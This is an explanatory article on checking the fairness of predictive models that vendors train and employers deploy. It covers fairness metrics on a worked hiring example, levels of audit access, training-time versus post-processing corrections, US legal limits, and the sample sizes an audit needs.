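# Checking the fairness of AI models trained by someone else before they are deployed

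## What a fairness check is and what the checker can see

A fairness check assesses whether a predictive model's decisions or mistakes burden some groups of people more than others. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. Employers, hospitals, banks and public agencies often rely on models that another organisation trained, and they need to know whether those models are fair before using them. The organisation that trained the model chose its training data and objective, but the people checking it may see little of either.

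For example, an employer may be about to buy a model that screens job applicants. A software company trained the model on applications to its earlier clients. The model scores each new application, and applicants who score above a cutoff go on to an interview. The software company is the vendor, and the employer is the deployer. The auditor, who carries out the fairness check, may be the employer's own analysts, a firm the employer hires, a regulator or a university researcher.

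*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems in which the résumé parser, the ranking algorithm and the filtering threshold come from different companies. A parser that shows no bias by itself can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and cutoff. Vendors design the algorithm but see little of how each client uses it, while employers carry the legal liability and often receive only a high-level summary.

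The phrase "third party" causes confusion here because it can describe either the model or the audit. A third-party model is a model trained by someone other than its deployer. A third-party audit is a check by an independent outsider. An employer's own staff can check a third-party model, and a journalist can run a third-party audit of a model the employer built.

Sources disagree about which audits count as "third-party". *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reserves the term for auditors who are neither insiders nor contractors, which leaves open whose contractors are excluded. If an employer hires a consultancy to test a vendor's model, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) would class the audit as second-party, because it follows the general auditing convention that a check by a contractual counterparty, or by a firm the counterparty hires, is second-party. *Addressing the regulatory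 gap* (2024) would class the same consultancy as a third party, because it has no contract with the developer. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), which governs the yearly bias audits the city requires for hiring tools, lists disqualifications instead of using these categories. An auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and may not work for, or hold a material financial interest in, either the employer or the vendor.

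### The measures, worked on one set of counts

Suppose the auditor has 2,000 past applications, half from Group A and half from Group B. A panel of recruiters has marked each applicant as qualified or not. The auditor runs the applications through the model at the employer's cutoff and gets these counts.

| | Applicants | Qualified | Qualified and selected | Unqualified | Unqualified and selected | All selected |
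|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 500 | 50 | 400 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 400 | 260 | 600 | 60 | 320 |

Write D = 1 for a decision to select, Y = 1 for a record that says "qualified", and G for the group. The selection rate, Pr(D = 1 | G), is 400/1,000 = 0.40 for Group A and 320/1,000 = 0.32 for Group B. Two common measures compare these rates, one by subtraction and one by division:

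Demographic parity gap = |Pr(D = 1 | G = A) − Pr(D = 1 | G = B)| = |0.40 − 0.32| = 0.08

Impact ratio for Group B = selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of the most selected group = 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.80

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define the gap as the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups, which for yes-or-no decisions equals the difference in selection rates. Zaccour and colleagues subtract the privileged group's rate from the other group's and keep the sign, so the result also shows which group is disadvantaged. The gap and the ratio can give very different impressions. For example, selection rates of 0.10 and 0.02 have a gap of 0.08 but a ratio of 0.20.

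When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the New York rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But an employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants uses a much higher cutoff, and the ratio between groups' rates could be quite different there.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) states in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The example's impact ratio of 0.80 is exactly at that threshold, and selecting one fewer person from Group B would have lowered it to 0.7975. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger differences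 may not if the numbers are small.

This yardstick's legal standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines through a final rule projected for November. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City's own rules require the impact ratio but set no pass mark.

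Neither the gap nor the ratio takes any account of who was qualified. For that the auditor needs two more rates:

True positive rate = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects: 350/500 = 0.70 for Group A and 260/400 = 0.65 for Group B

False positive rate = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), the share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects: 50/500 = 0.10 for Group A and 60/600 = 0.10 for Group B

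Equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines as independence between prediction and group once the outcome is known, requires both rates to match:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The model meets only half of this requirement. Its false positive rates are equal, but a qualified applicant has a 65 per cent chance of an interview in Group B and a 70 per cent chance in Group A. Some auditors combine the two comparisons into one number, the average odds difference, which here is ½ × [(0.65 − 0.70) + (0.10 − 0.10)] = −0.025. This average can hide differences between the groups, because a shortfall in one rate and an equal excess in the other cancel out.

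The two families of measure are linked because a group's selection rate is its true positive rate times the share qualified, plus its false positive rate times the share unqualified. If Group B's true positive rate rose to 0.70, equalized odds would hold exactly, and the group's selection rate would be 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.34. The gap in selection rates would shrink only from 0.08 to 0.06. The remaining gap arises because a smaller share of Group B is recorded as qualified. A model that reproduced the panel's judgements perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but select 50 per cent of Group A and 40 per cent of Group B, a wider gap than the real model's.

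Measures that use the recorded outcome are reliable only if the record is right. Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups, so a model can match the record and still be unfair. If the panel wrongly marked 100 qualified people in Group B as unqualified, and the model selected 10 of them, Group B's actual true positive rate is 270/500 = 0.54, and its shortfall against Group A is 0.16 instead of 0.05. No calculation on the panel's own labels would reveal this. The demographic parity gap stays at 0.08 because it doesn't use the labels. Zaccour and colleagues used demographic parity for a model predicting reoffending, arguing that re-arrest records reflect a history of racial bias.

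The results also depend on which applicants go into the table. Held-out data are records that the vendor kept out of training for testing, because a model may do better on the records it learned from than on new ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the population on which a vendor trained or tested a model and the one on which a deployer uses it. For example, if only 300 of every 1,000 Group B applicants to this employer were qualified, and all the error rates stayed the same, Group B's selection rate would fall to 0.265 and the impact ratio to 0.66.

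### The choices that come before the sale

Before the employer sees the model, the vendor makes a series of decisions that affect all of these numbers. The table lists these decisions in order for a vendor that runs the model on its own computers, returns scores and supplies a short written summary.

| Decision | In the example | Can the buyer see it? | Can the buyer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
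| Target: the outcome to predict | Recruiters' past judgements of who was qualified | Only as the summary describes it | No |
| Data: the records to learn from | Applications to the vendor's earlier clients | Only as the summary describes them | No |
| Features: the facts about each applicant that the model uses | Years of experience, gaps in employment, words in the résumé | In part: the buyer knows what it submits but not what the vendor derives from it | Only where the product lets the buyer leave a field out |
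| Objective: the quantity that training maximises or minimises | Overall accuracy, perhaps with a penalty for unequal results | Rarely | No |
| Threshold: the score needed for an interview | A cutoff on the score | Yes | Yes |

The training objective is perhaps the least familiar of these, and it affects fairness directly. To get models with a wide range of fairness gaps for their experiments, Goyal and colleagues added a term to the objective: the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, multiplied by a weight that they varied from −0.8 to 0.8. A positive weight penalises the difference and a negative one rewards it. A buyer of one of these models would not be told the weight.

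*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a case outside hiring. Around 2017, an objective in Facebook's news feed gave reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

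Of the five decisions, then, the employer fully controls only the last. It can lower the cutoff, and it can decline to buy.

### Levels of access

An auditor may see more or less than the buyer does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four main kinds.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. This is enough to compute every measure above if the auditor has suitable applications labelled with each applicant's group and outcome. The auditor can also run paired tests, which compare the scores of two applications that differ in a single detail, such as a name or a year out of work. The findings depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. If the vendor has placed a filter in front of the model, the auditor cannot distinguish the filter's effects from the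 model's.

Grey-box access also gives the auditor a limited view of the model's internals. If the product returned only "interview" or "reject", the raw score behind that answer would be grey-box information. With the scores, an auditor could see how narrowly the rejected applicants in Group B had missed the cutoff and recompute the impact ratio at other cutoffs. Deeper grey-box access exposes some of a neural network's intermediate values.

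White-box access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including its parameters and internal computations, and retrain it experimentally. The auditor can then check whether the model infers an applicant's sex from other details even though no field asks for it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this kind of check with a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal representations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a batch of innocuous answers. They also describe a compromise, "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the vendor's machines but cannot copy the parameters.

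Outside-the-box access covers information about how the vendor made and tested the model and how deployers use it, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. A standard summary such as a model card also counts, though it is far less informative than full records. This access lets an auditor trace a disparity to its source, such as a training set drawn almost entirely from Group A.

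Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model, rather than a higher level of it. An auditor can have every parameter of a model and still be unable to examine its training data. Documents cannot replace the model either, because an auditor needs a working model to run tests and because, as Cen and Alur explain, the same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. Definitions of white-box access also vary. Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure, while Casper and colleagues class both as outside-the-box access, so a contract that promises "white-box access" should list what it includes.

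Some auditors have even less access. Zaccour and colleagues recount that in 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables of past decisions and outcomes by group. It could not query the model, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. In one example from the New York rules, an employer asks its vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor historical data from several other employers. An auditor can calculate every measure in this section from a table of counts like the one above, without access to the model. The auditor must then trust that the counts describe the model on sale and that the other employers' applicants resemble this one's. Researchers disagree about how much access is enough, and the answer depends partly on what the auditor wants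 to find out.

### Three questions a check may have to answer

The measures above show whether a model's results differ between groups. In the example they do, by 8 percentage points in the selection rate and 5 in the true positive rate. To calculate such differences, an auditor needs the model's decisions and each person's group membership, plus trustworthy outcome data for the error rates.

The counts only partly explain why the groups differ. They show that most of the selection gap arises because the panel marked fewer people in Group B as qualified, but not whether the panel was right. They also don't explain why the model misses more of Group B's qualified applicants. It might penalise career breaks that are more common in Group B, or it might have learned from too few Group B records. Paired tests could reveal a penalty for career breaks, but confirming a shortage of records would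 require examining the training data.

A less unequal model could select 340 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants from Group A, and 270 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants from Group B. Like the original, it would select 720 people and agree with the panel on 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants. But its impact ratio would be 0.85, and its true positive rates would be 0.68 for Group A and 0.675 for Group B. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that such alternatives may well exist, because there are often many equally accurate ways to select among individuals, some with more disparate impact than others. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

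American employment law addresses related questions in three steps. According to an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, a complainant under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The EEOC guidelines say the employer should investigate suitable alternatives when validating a selection procedure, while the opinion stresses that the complainant must produce specific evidence of one.

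Either way, whoever has to find the alternative model may not have trained the original and may not easily be able to train another. Sceptics add that the search has no clear stopping point, since the next attempt might always find a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a statistical procedure for establishing that a firm has searched enough, but it is designed for the firm developing the model. The employer in the example can compare rival products and try other cutoffs, but to learn whether its vendor could have built a fairer model, it would need the training data or the vendor's record of the models it tried and discarded.

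## Training a fair model compared with correcting a finished one

The vendor in the running example can change how its model learns, while the employer can change only how it uses the model's answers. How much this matters depends on how much unfairness the employer can remove after training, and how many extra wrong decisions it must accept to do so. A 2017 mathematical proof shows that this number can be very large. But a large 2023 experiment found that correcting a finished model worked at least as well as every training method it tested.

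### Building fairness in during training

The simplest training method, reweighting, makes some training records count more than others, so that group and outcome are no longer linked. Each record gets this weight:

Weight = Pr(G) × Pr(Y) ÷ Pr(G, Y)

Suppose the vendor's training records had the same make-up as the employer's 2,000 applications, of which 45 per cent came from qualified people. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 450 qualified applicants. Group A has 500, so each of them gets a weight of 450/500 = 0.90. Group B has 400, so each of them gets a weight of 450/400 = 1.125. Once the unqualified applicants are weighted in the same way, 45 per cent of each group counts as qualified, and the vendor trains the model as usual.

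The developer fixes these weights in advance, and nothing adjusts them if the finished model still selects the groups at different rates. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Their own method keeps changing the weights until the disparity is small enough. For demographic parity, it solves this problem:

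Minimise err(Q) subject to |Pr(D = 1 | G = g) − Pr(D = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

Here Q is a mixture of models, from which the system draws one at random for each decision. The term err(Q) is the share of wrong decisions, and ε is the largest difference the developer will tolerate between a group's selection rate and the overall rate. The example's model selects 36 per cent of all applicants, 40 per cent of Group A and 32 per cent of Group B. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.04, so setting ε at 0.01 would rule this model out.

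Agarwal and colleagues write the constraints in the general form Mμ(Q) ≤ c. The list μ(Q) holds the rates for each group, the matrix M turns them into differences, and c holds the largest difference allowed in each case. Equalized odds fits the same form, with separate rates for qualified and unqualified people. The method then attaches a price, λ, to each constraint and adds the cost of violations to the error:

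L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c)

Training becomes a game between two players, one choosing models to make L small and the other choosing penalty weights for the constraints to make L large. In each round, the second player raises the weights on the constraints that the models so far have violated, and the first player trains a new model with those weights. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

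An ordinary learning algorithm can play the first role, because the penalties translate into weights on the training records. Suppose that in one round the net penalty is 0.1 for Group A, whose selection rate is too high, and −0.1 for Group B, whose rate is too low. The method divides each penalty by the group's share of the records, here one half. Selecting anyone from Group A therefore adds 0.2 to the model's total penalty, and selecting anyone from Group B subtracts 0.2. An ordinary mistake adds 1, which gives the weights in the last column.

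| Training record | Weight under reweighting | Weight in this round of the reductions method |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Group A, unqualified | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Group B, qualified | 1.125 | 1.20 |
| Group B, unqualified | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The two sets of weights are skewed in the same direction, but the second set changes from round to round. The developer needs every training record, each person's group and the ability to retrain many times. A buyer normally has none of these. However, the finished model can make a decision without data on the applicant's group.

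Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets of roughly 8,000 to 60,000 people, with tasks such as predicting income or who would pass the bar exam. It matched or beat reweighting, relabelling of borderline training records, and correction after training. Models corrected after training had disparities statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they sometimes made more mistakes than models trained with the new method at a similar disparity. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) points out that changing only the data lets an organisation that distributes data build fairness in before release, without controlling what others train on it. In that paper's comparison, though, methods applied during training tended to give better trade-offs.

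### Correcting a finished model

Post-processing changes a model's decisions without changing the model. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the corrected decision may depend only on the model's output, the person's group and, if necessary, chance. The employer needs each person's model output, group and recorded outcome from a sample of past cases to work out the correction, and each new applicant's output and group to apply it. The employer does not need the résumés, the training data or the model's parameters.

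Suppose the vendor's product returns only "interview" or "reject". The model selects 70 per cent of Group A's qualified applicants and 65 per cent of Group B's, and the employer wants to raise the second figure to 70. It has no way to tell one rejected applicant from another, so it must accept some of them at random. If it accepts a share p of Group B's rejected applicants, the rates become:

True positive rate = 0.65 + 0.35p

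False positive rate = 0.10 + 0.90p

The share of qualified Group B applicants who are interviewed reaches 0.70 when p = 1/7, and the share of unqualified ones is then about 0.23. The employer interviews about 97 more applicants from Group B, 20 qualified and 77 unqualified. This raises Group B's selection rate from 0.32 to about 0.42, slightly above Group A's.

This gives qualified people in both groups the same chance, but it doesn't satisfy equalized odds, because the false positive rates now differ widely. The most accurate correction that does satisfy equalized odds makes Group A worse off. The employer turns away 30 of the 400 people selected from Group A at random and accepts 5 of the 600 rejected. Group A's true positive rate falls to 0.65, its false positive rate stays at 0.10, and nobody in Group B gains. The original model's decisions differed from the recruiters' panel's on 400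 of the 2,000 applicants. With the equalized odds correction, they differ on 425, and with the correction that raises Group B's rate, they differ on about 457.

If the employer has the scores behind the decisions, it can lower the cutoff for Group B and accept the people who only just missed it, who are more likely to be qualified than a random rejected applicant. About a fifth of Group B's rejected applicants are qualified. If two-fifths of those just below the cutoff were qualified, the employer would find its 20 qualified people in 50 extra interviews instead of 97, and the false positive rate would rise to 0.15 instead of 0.23. Equalizing true positive rates then requires no random decisions. Equalized odds may still require them, because both groups must have the same true and false positive rates, and the group for which the scores work less well limits which rates both can reach.

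However, a cutoff can't change how the model ranks people within a group. If the model marks applicants down for career breaks, some qualified people in Group B may rank below hundreds of unqualified ones, and any cutoff low enough to accept them will also accept the unqualified people above them. Retraining the model with a better measure of experience, or with more records from Group B, might move the qualified people up. The vendor could then raise Group B's true positive rate without raising its false positive rate.

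Errors in the recorded outcomes also carry over into the correction. If the panel had wrongly marked 100 qualified people in Group B as unqualified, as in the earlier illustration of label bias, accepting one in seven rejected applicants would equalize the recorded true positive rates, but the actual rate for Group B would be only about 0.61. Training with a fairness constraint has the same weakness if the constraint uses the same labels.

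### A proof that correction can fail badly

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which even the best possible correction is useless. In a hiring version of this case, half of all applicants are qualified, and the model's only inputs are each applicant's group and whether they passed a skills test. Group membership matches qualification with probability 1 − ε, and the test result matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is any number between 0 and 1/4. With ε = 0.05, group membership matches qualification 95 per cent of the time and the test result matches it 90 per cent of the time.

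A vendor that trains only for accuracy gets a model that ignores the test, selects everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. This model is wrong 5 per cent of the time. An employer that sees only the model's decisions can't distinguish between candidates in the same group, because they all get the same answer. It can equalise the error rates only by giving both groups the same chance of selection whatever their qualifications, which is wrong half the time. A vendor that trained with a fairness constraint would get a model that uses the test and is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. As ε gets smaller, the fair model's error approaches zero, while the corrected model's error stays at 50 per cent.

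The failure depends on what the model was trained to produce. Suppose the vendor had instead trained it to estimate each person's probability of being qualified, and suppose test results don't depend on group once qualification is known. In the mostly qualified group, the model would give estimates of about 0.99 for people who passed the test and 0.68 for those who failed. In the other group, it would give about 0.32 for those who passed and 0.01 for those who failed. A single cutoff of 0.5 still reproduces the discriminatory model. But a cutoff of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second selects exactly the people who passed the test, so the employer recovers the fair model without retraining.

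Scores don't always help, though. In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the vendor uses a type of model that can rely on only one fact. When trained for accuracy, it relies on group membership, so its scores contain no information about the test result, and no correction can recover it. They conclude that developers must in general consider fairness during training. Their own procedure also uses correction. It trains with a fairness constraint on half the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining unfairness.

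*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* includes a theorem about when correction is safe. Compare the vendor's scores with ideal ones, which give the true probability of the outcome based on everything known about each person. Let d be the largest difference, at any cutoff and for any combination of group and outcome, between the shares of people whom the two sets of scores place above the cutoff. Then:

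Loss of the corrected model ≤ loss of the best possible fair model + 2√2 × d

If d is 0.01, the penalty for correcting a finished model instead of training a fair one is at most about 0.03, on a scale where the worst possible mistake counts as 1. A buyer can't calculate d, because nobody has the ideal scores. But the theorem gives buyers a reason to look for a model whose scores are accurate for every group.

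### What happens on real data

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the conventional view that methods applied during training typically achieve the best balance of accuracy and fairness, while post-processing is the natural choice for proprietary systems. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the claim about training methods on a large scale. Hardt had some stake in the result because he co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced the post-processing correction, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results.

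Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers usually corrected a model until its error rates were exactly equal across groups, then compared it with rivals that were more accurate partly because they still had a small gap. The rivals also often started from better underlying models. To remove the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that allows a gap of any chosen size. To remove the second, they invented "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses the cutoffs for each group that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so models can be compared on equal terms.

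The experiment covered 11,000 models, six datasets and 11 test scenarios. Five of the datasets came from a US Census survey, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and tasks such as predicting income, employment or health insurance coverage. The protected attribute was race, in four groups. Cruz and Hardt used four standard types of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods, including two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' approach. They trained each of the resulting 20 combinations with 50 different settings on every dataset. They then took the model with the most accurate underlying scores, corrected it to every size of gap in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on fresh data.

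On every dataset, the corrected model matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The correction also added little time, whereas one of Agarwal and colleagues' methods took about ten times as long to train as the plain model it was built on.

Cruz and Hardt argue that Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples didn't appear because modern methods produce nearly ideal scores on this kind of data. The best model on every census dataset used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees and works well on data in tables. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or free text, so the result may not hold for a model that reads whole résumés.

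The result also applies less directly to a buyer, who has whichever model the vendor chose to sell, because Cruz and Hardt corrected the best of 1,000 models. On three of the five census datasets, the model with the best underlying scores had been trained with a fairness method. The experiment shows that adjusting thresholds is enough for an excellent model, but not that it is enough for a mediocre one.

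Later work mostly supports this reading. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits training-time methods into two steps, training a model only for accuracy and then adjusting its predictions, and reports almost the same performance as the original methods. For models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that developers can concentrate on building the best ordinary model and then correct it for demographic parity. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also finds post-processing the most reliable approach for models trained on synthetic data designed to protect privacy, although one of the three post-processing methods it tested was erratic. Combining fair training with correction doesn't seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair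 Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination generally gave results between those of the two methods alone.

Some evidence instead favours training a fair model. On the Adult dataset, a standard income-prediction test, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3 per cent accuracy for its training method and 80.3 per cent for post-processing, with equalized odds gaps of about 2 percentage points for both. However, Cruz and Hardt's criticism applies to this comparison unless both methods started from equally good underlying scores.

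An off-the-shelf correction tool is less reliable than the theory suggests. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one from Fairlearn, a free software toolkit, to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The tool narrowed the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations where it had been above 0.2, but widened it in three of the four where it had been below 0.05. In one farm-lending model, for example, the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031.

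Four of the five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth arose because the tool set its cutoffs on the model's training records, which the model had almost memorised. This widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, but setting the cutoffs on held-out data reduced it to 0.007. A buyer can avoid this problem by setting the cutoffs on its own past cases, provided the vendor didn't train the model on them.

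An auditor who looks only at the ratio can also approve a bad correction. In consumer loan data, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The tool brought the ratio close to 1 by raising the share flagged in every income band from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent. Only 20 per cent of borrowers defaulted, so the corrected model wrongly flagged far more people than the original. The tool also changed the definition of accuracy that the cutoffs were meant to maximise, and Narla didn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness constraint.

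### Legal limits on using group membership

Separate cutoffs require the employer to treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group. American law calls this disparate treatment. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* explains that the term covers explicit use of protected characteristics as well as intentional discrimination. Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Title VII has also specifically prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the screening model counts as such a test, an employer that lowered the interview cutoff for one racial group, as in the worked example, would probably break this rule.

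Elsewhere, it may be hard to get the data at all. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, among other things. They also describe US credit rules that require lenders to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex.

These limits favour the vendor, because Agarwal and colleagues' method uses group membership only in training, and the finished model can apply the same rule to everyone. Some newer corrections also don't need group membership when a decision is made. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024), for example, adjusts a finished model's predictions using a technique from fair training, in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group. Cruz and Hardt's experiment set cutoffs by race,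 so it doesn't show which approach works best where decisions aren't allowed to depend on race.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If an employer can't use separate cutoffs, it may need a less discriminatory model of the kind described earlier. To work out when one is possible, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* measures a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, with the false positive rate weighted by how serious false positives are. It then calculates the level of usefulness above which equalizing selection rates would necessarily make a model less useful. For the 2,000 applicants in the example, with a weight of 1, this threshold is 0.91. The vendor's model scores 0.678 − 0.10 = 0.58, so some way of choosing applicants would be at least as useful and have no demographic parity gap. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone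 could find it using only the facts in a résumé.

Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but finding a less discriminatory one may be easy. In the same work, researchers retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of its training data, picked the version with the smallest disparity on one set of records and tested it on another. On the Adult dataset, the disparity of one type of model fell by about 1 percentage point while its usefulness rose slightly. For another type, disparity fell by 4.5 points with no statistically significant loss of usefulness. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, no improvement was statistically significant.

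*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) recommends searching more widely by varying the choices developers make at each stage, such as which features to include, how to fill in missing data and how to configure the learning algorithm. Developers already try many such variations to improve accuracy, so also comparing the disparities each one produces adds little work. The paper's main example is Upstart, an American company whose model helps decide who gets a loan. An independent monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's input features, along with different training settings, and found alternatives with less disparity and comparable performance.

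The monitor could do this because Upstart had agreed to the scrutiny. Outsiders usually can't, which is why Black and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search before they use a model, instead of leaving the task to the people who sue them. They made this argument before the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the federal hiring guidelines. They also acknowledge that an already accurate model leaves little room for improvement, that nobody knows in advance which changes will help, and that the search costs money.

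Whoever holds the training data can also check it for signs of unfairness before training a model. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, ran 1,600 tests using four types of model and five datasets. When they varied the make-up of the training data, disparities in the recorded outcomes and in the models' predictions mostly rose and fell together. A vendor could therefore get an early warning with little effort by measuring disparities in the data, but a buyer without the data can't.

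A buyer can run a cruder search by comparing vendors. The employer could send the same past applications to several rival products, set each product's cutoff to give the same number of interviews, and compare both the disparities and the share of qualified people selected. It would have perhaps four or five models to choose from instead of hundreds, but products built by different companies, with different data and targets, may differ more than retrained copies of one model.

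The employer should then test the product with the smallest measured gap on a second batch of applications, because that result may have been due to chance. In one of the Adult experiments, the version that looked least discriminatory on the first set of records was also the least discriminatory on the second only 37 per cent of the time. This also means that if the employer requests the vendor's record of discarded models, the record will be harder to interpret. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model with less disparity could be evidence against a company, but even a company that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer.

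A deployer with enough records of its own can also retrain a model locally. Researchers have compared this option with leaving the model unchanged for predicting hospital readmission. Controlling the training does not guarantee success, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair model of its own.

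## How many cases a fairness estimate needs

Every rate in the running example comes from a sample of past applications, and another sample would have given somewhat different rates. A fairness check is therefore a statistical estimate, and its precision depends on how many people from each group are in the audit set, the records the auditor uses to calculate the measures.

### The margin of error

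Suppose a model selects a share a of Group A's applicants in the long run and a share b of Group B's. The auditor scores each applicant in the sample as 1 if the model selects them and 0 if it doesn't. For Group A, a single score has variance a(1 − a), and the average of m independent scores has variance a(1 − a)/m. The same holds for Group B with n applicants. When the auditor subtracts one average from the other, the variances add. The square root of the total is the standard error, which measures how far the estimated gap typically lies from the true one:

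Standard error = √[a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n]

About 95 per cent of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so auditors often report that distance as the margin of error. For an audit set with 200 people from each group, the margin is:

1.96 × √[0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.32 × 0.68/200] = 0.094

The example's gap of 0.08 is smaller than this margin, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the model selects both groups at the same rate. With all 1,000 people from each group, the margin falls to 0.042, and the true gap probably lies between 0.038 and 0.122. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so five times as many records reduce it by only a little more than half.

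Even with 1,000 people per group, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent range of 0.71 to 0.90 around a measured impact ratio of 0.80. That range is too wide to tell whether the model meets the four-fifths threshold.

Estimating error rates takes still more data. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the variance of a true positive rate must be divided by the share of the group that is qualified, because only qualified people count towards the rate. With the example's 500 and 400 qualified applicants, the gap of 0.05 between the groups' true positive rates has a margin of error of 0.062, so the model's apparent tendency to miss more of Group B's qualified applicants could be due to chance. With 200 people per group, the margin would be 0.138.

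An auditor can also work backwards from the gap that matters to the number of records needed. For a sample divided between the groups in the most efficient way, Singh and colleagues give this formula:

Total records = [(1.96 + 0.84) × (σ for Group A + σ for Group B) ÷ (expected gap − tolerated gap)]²

Here σ is the square root of each group's variance before dividing by the number of people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. An auditor who tolerates no gap needs about 1,120 applications to detect the example's difference in selection rates. Detecting the difference in true positive rates takes about 6,170, three times as many as the employer has.

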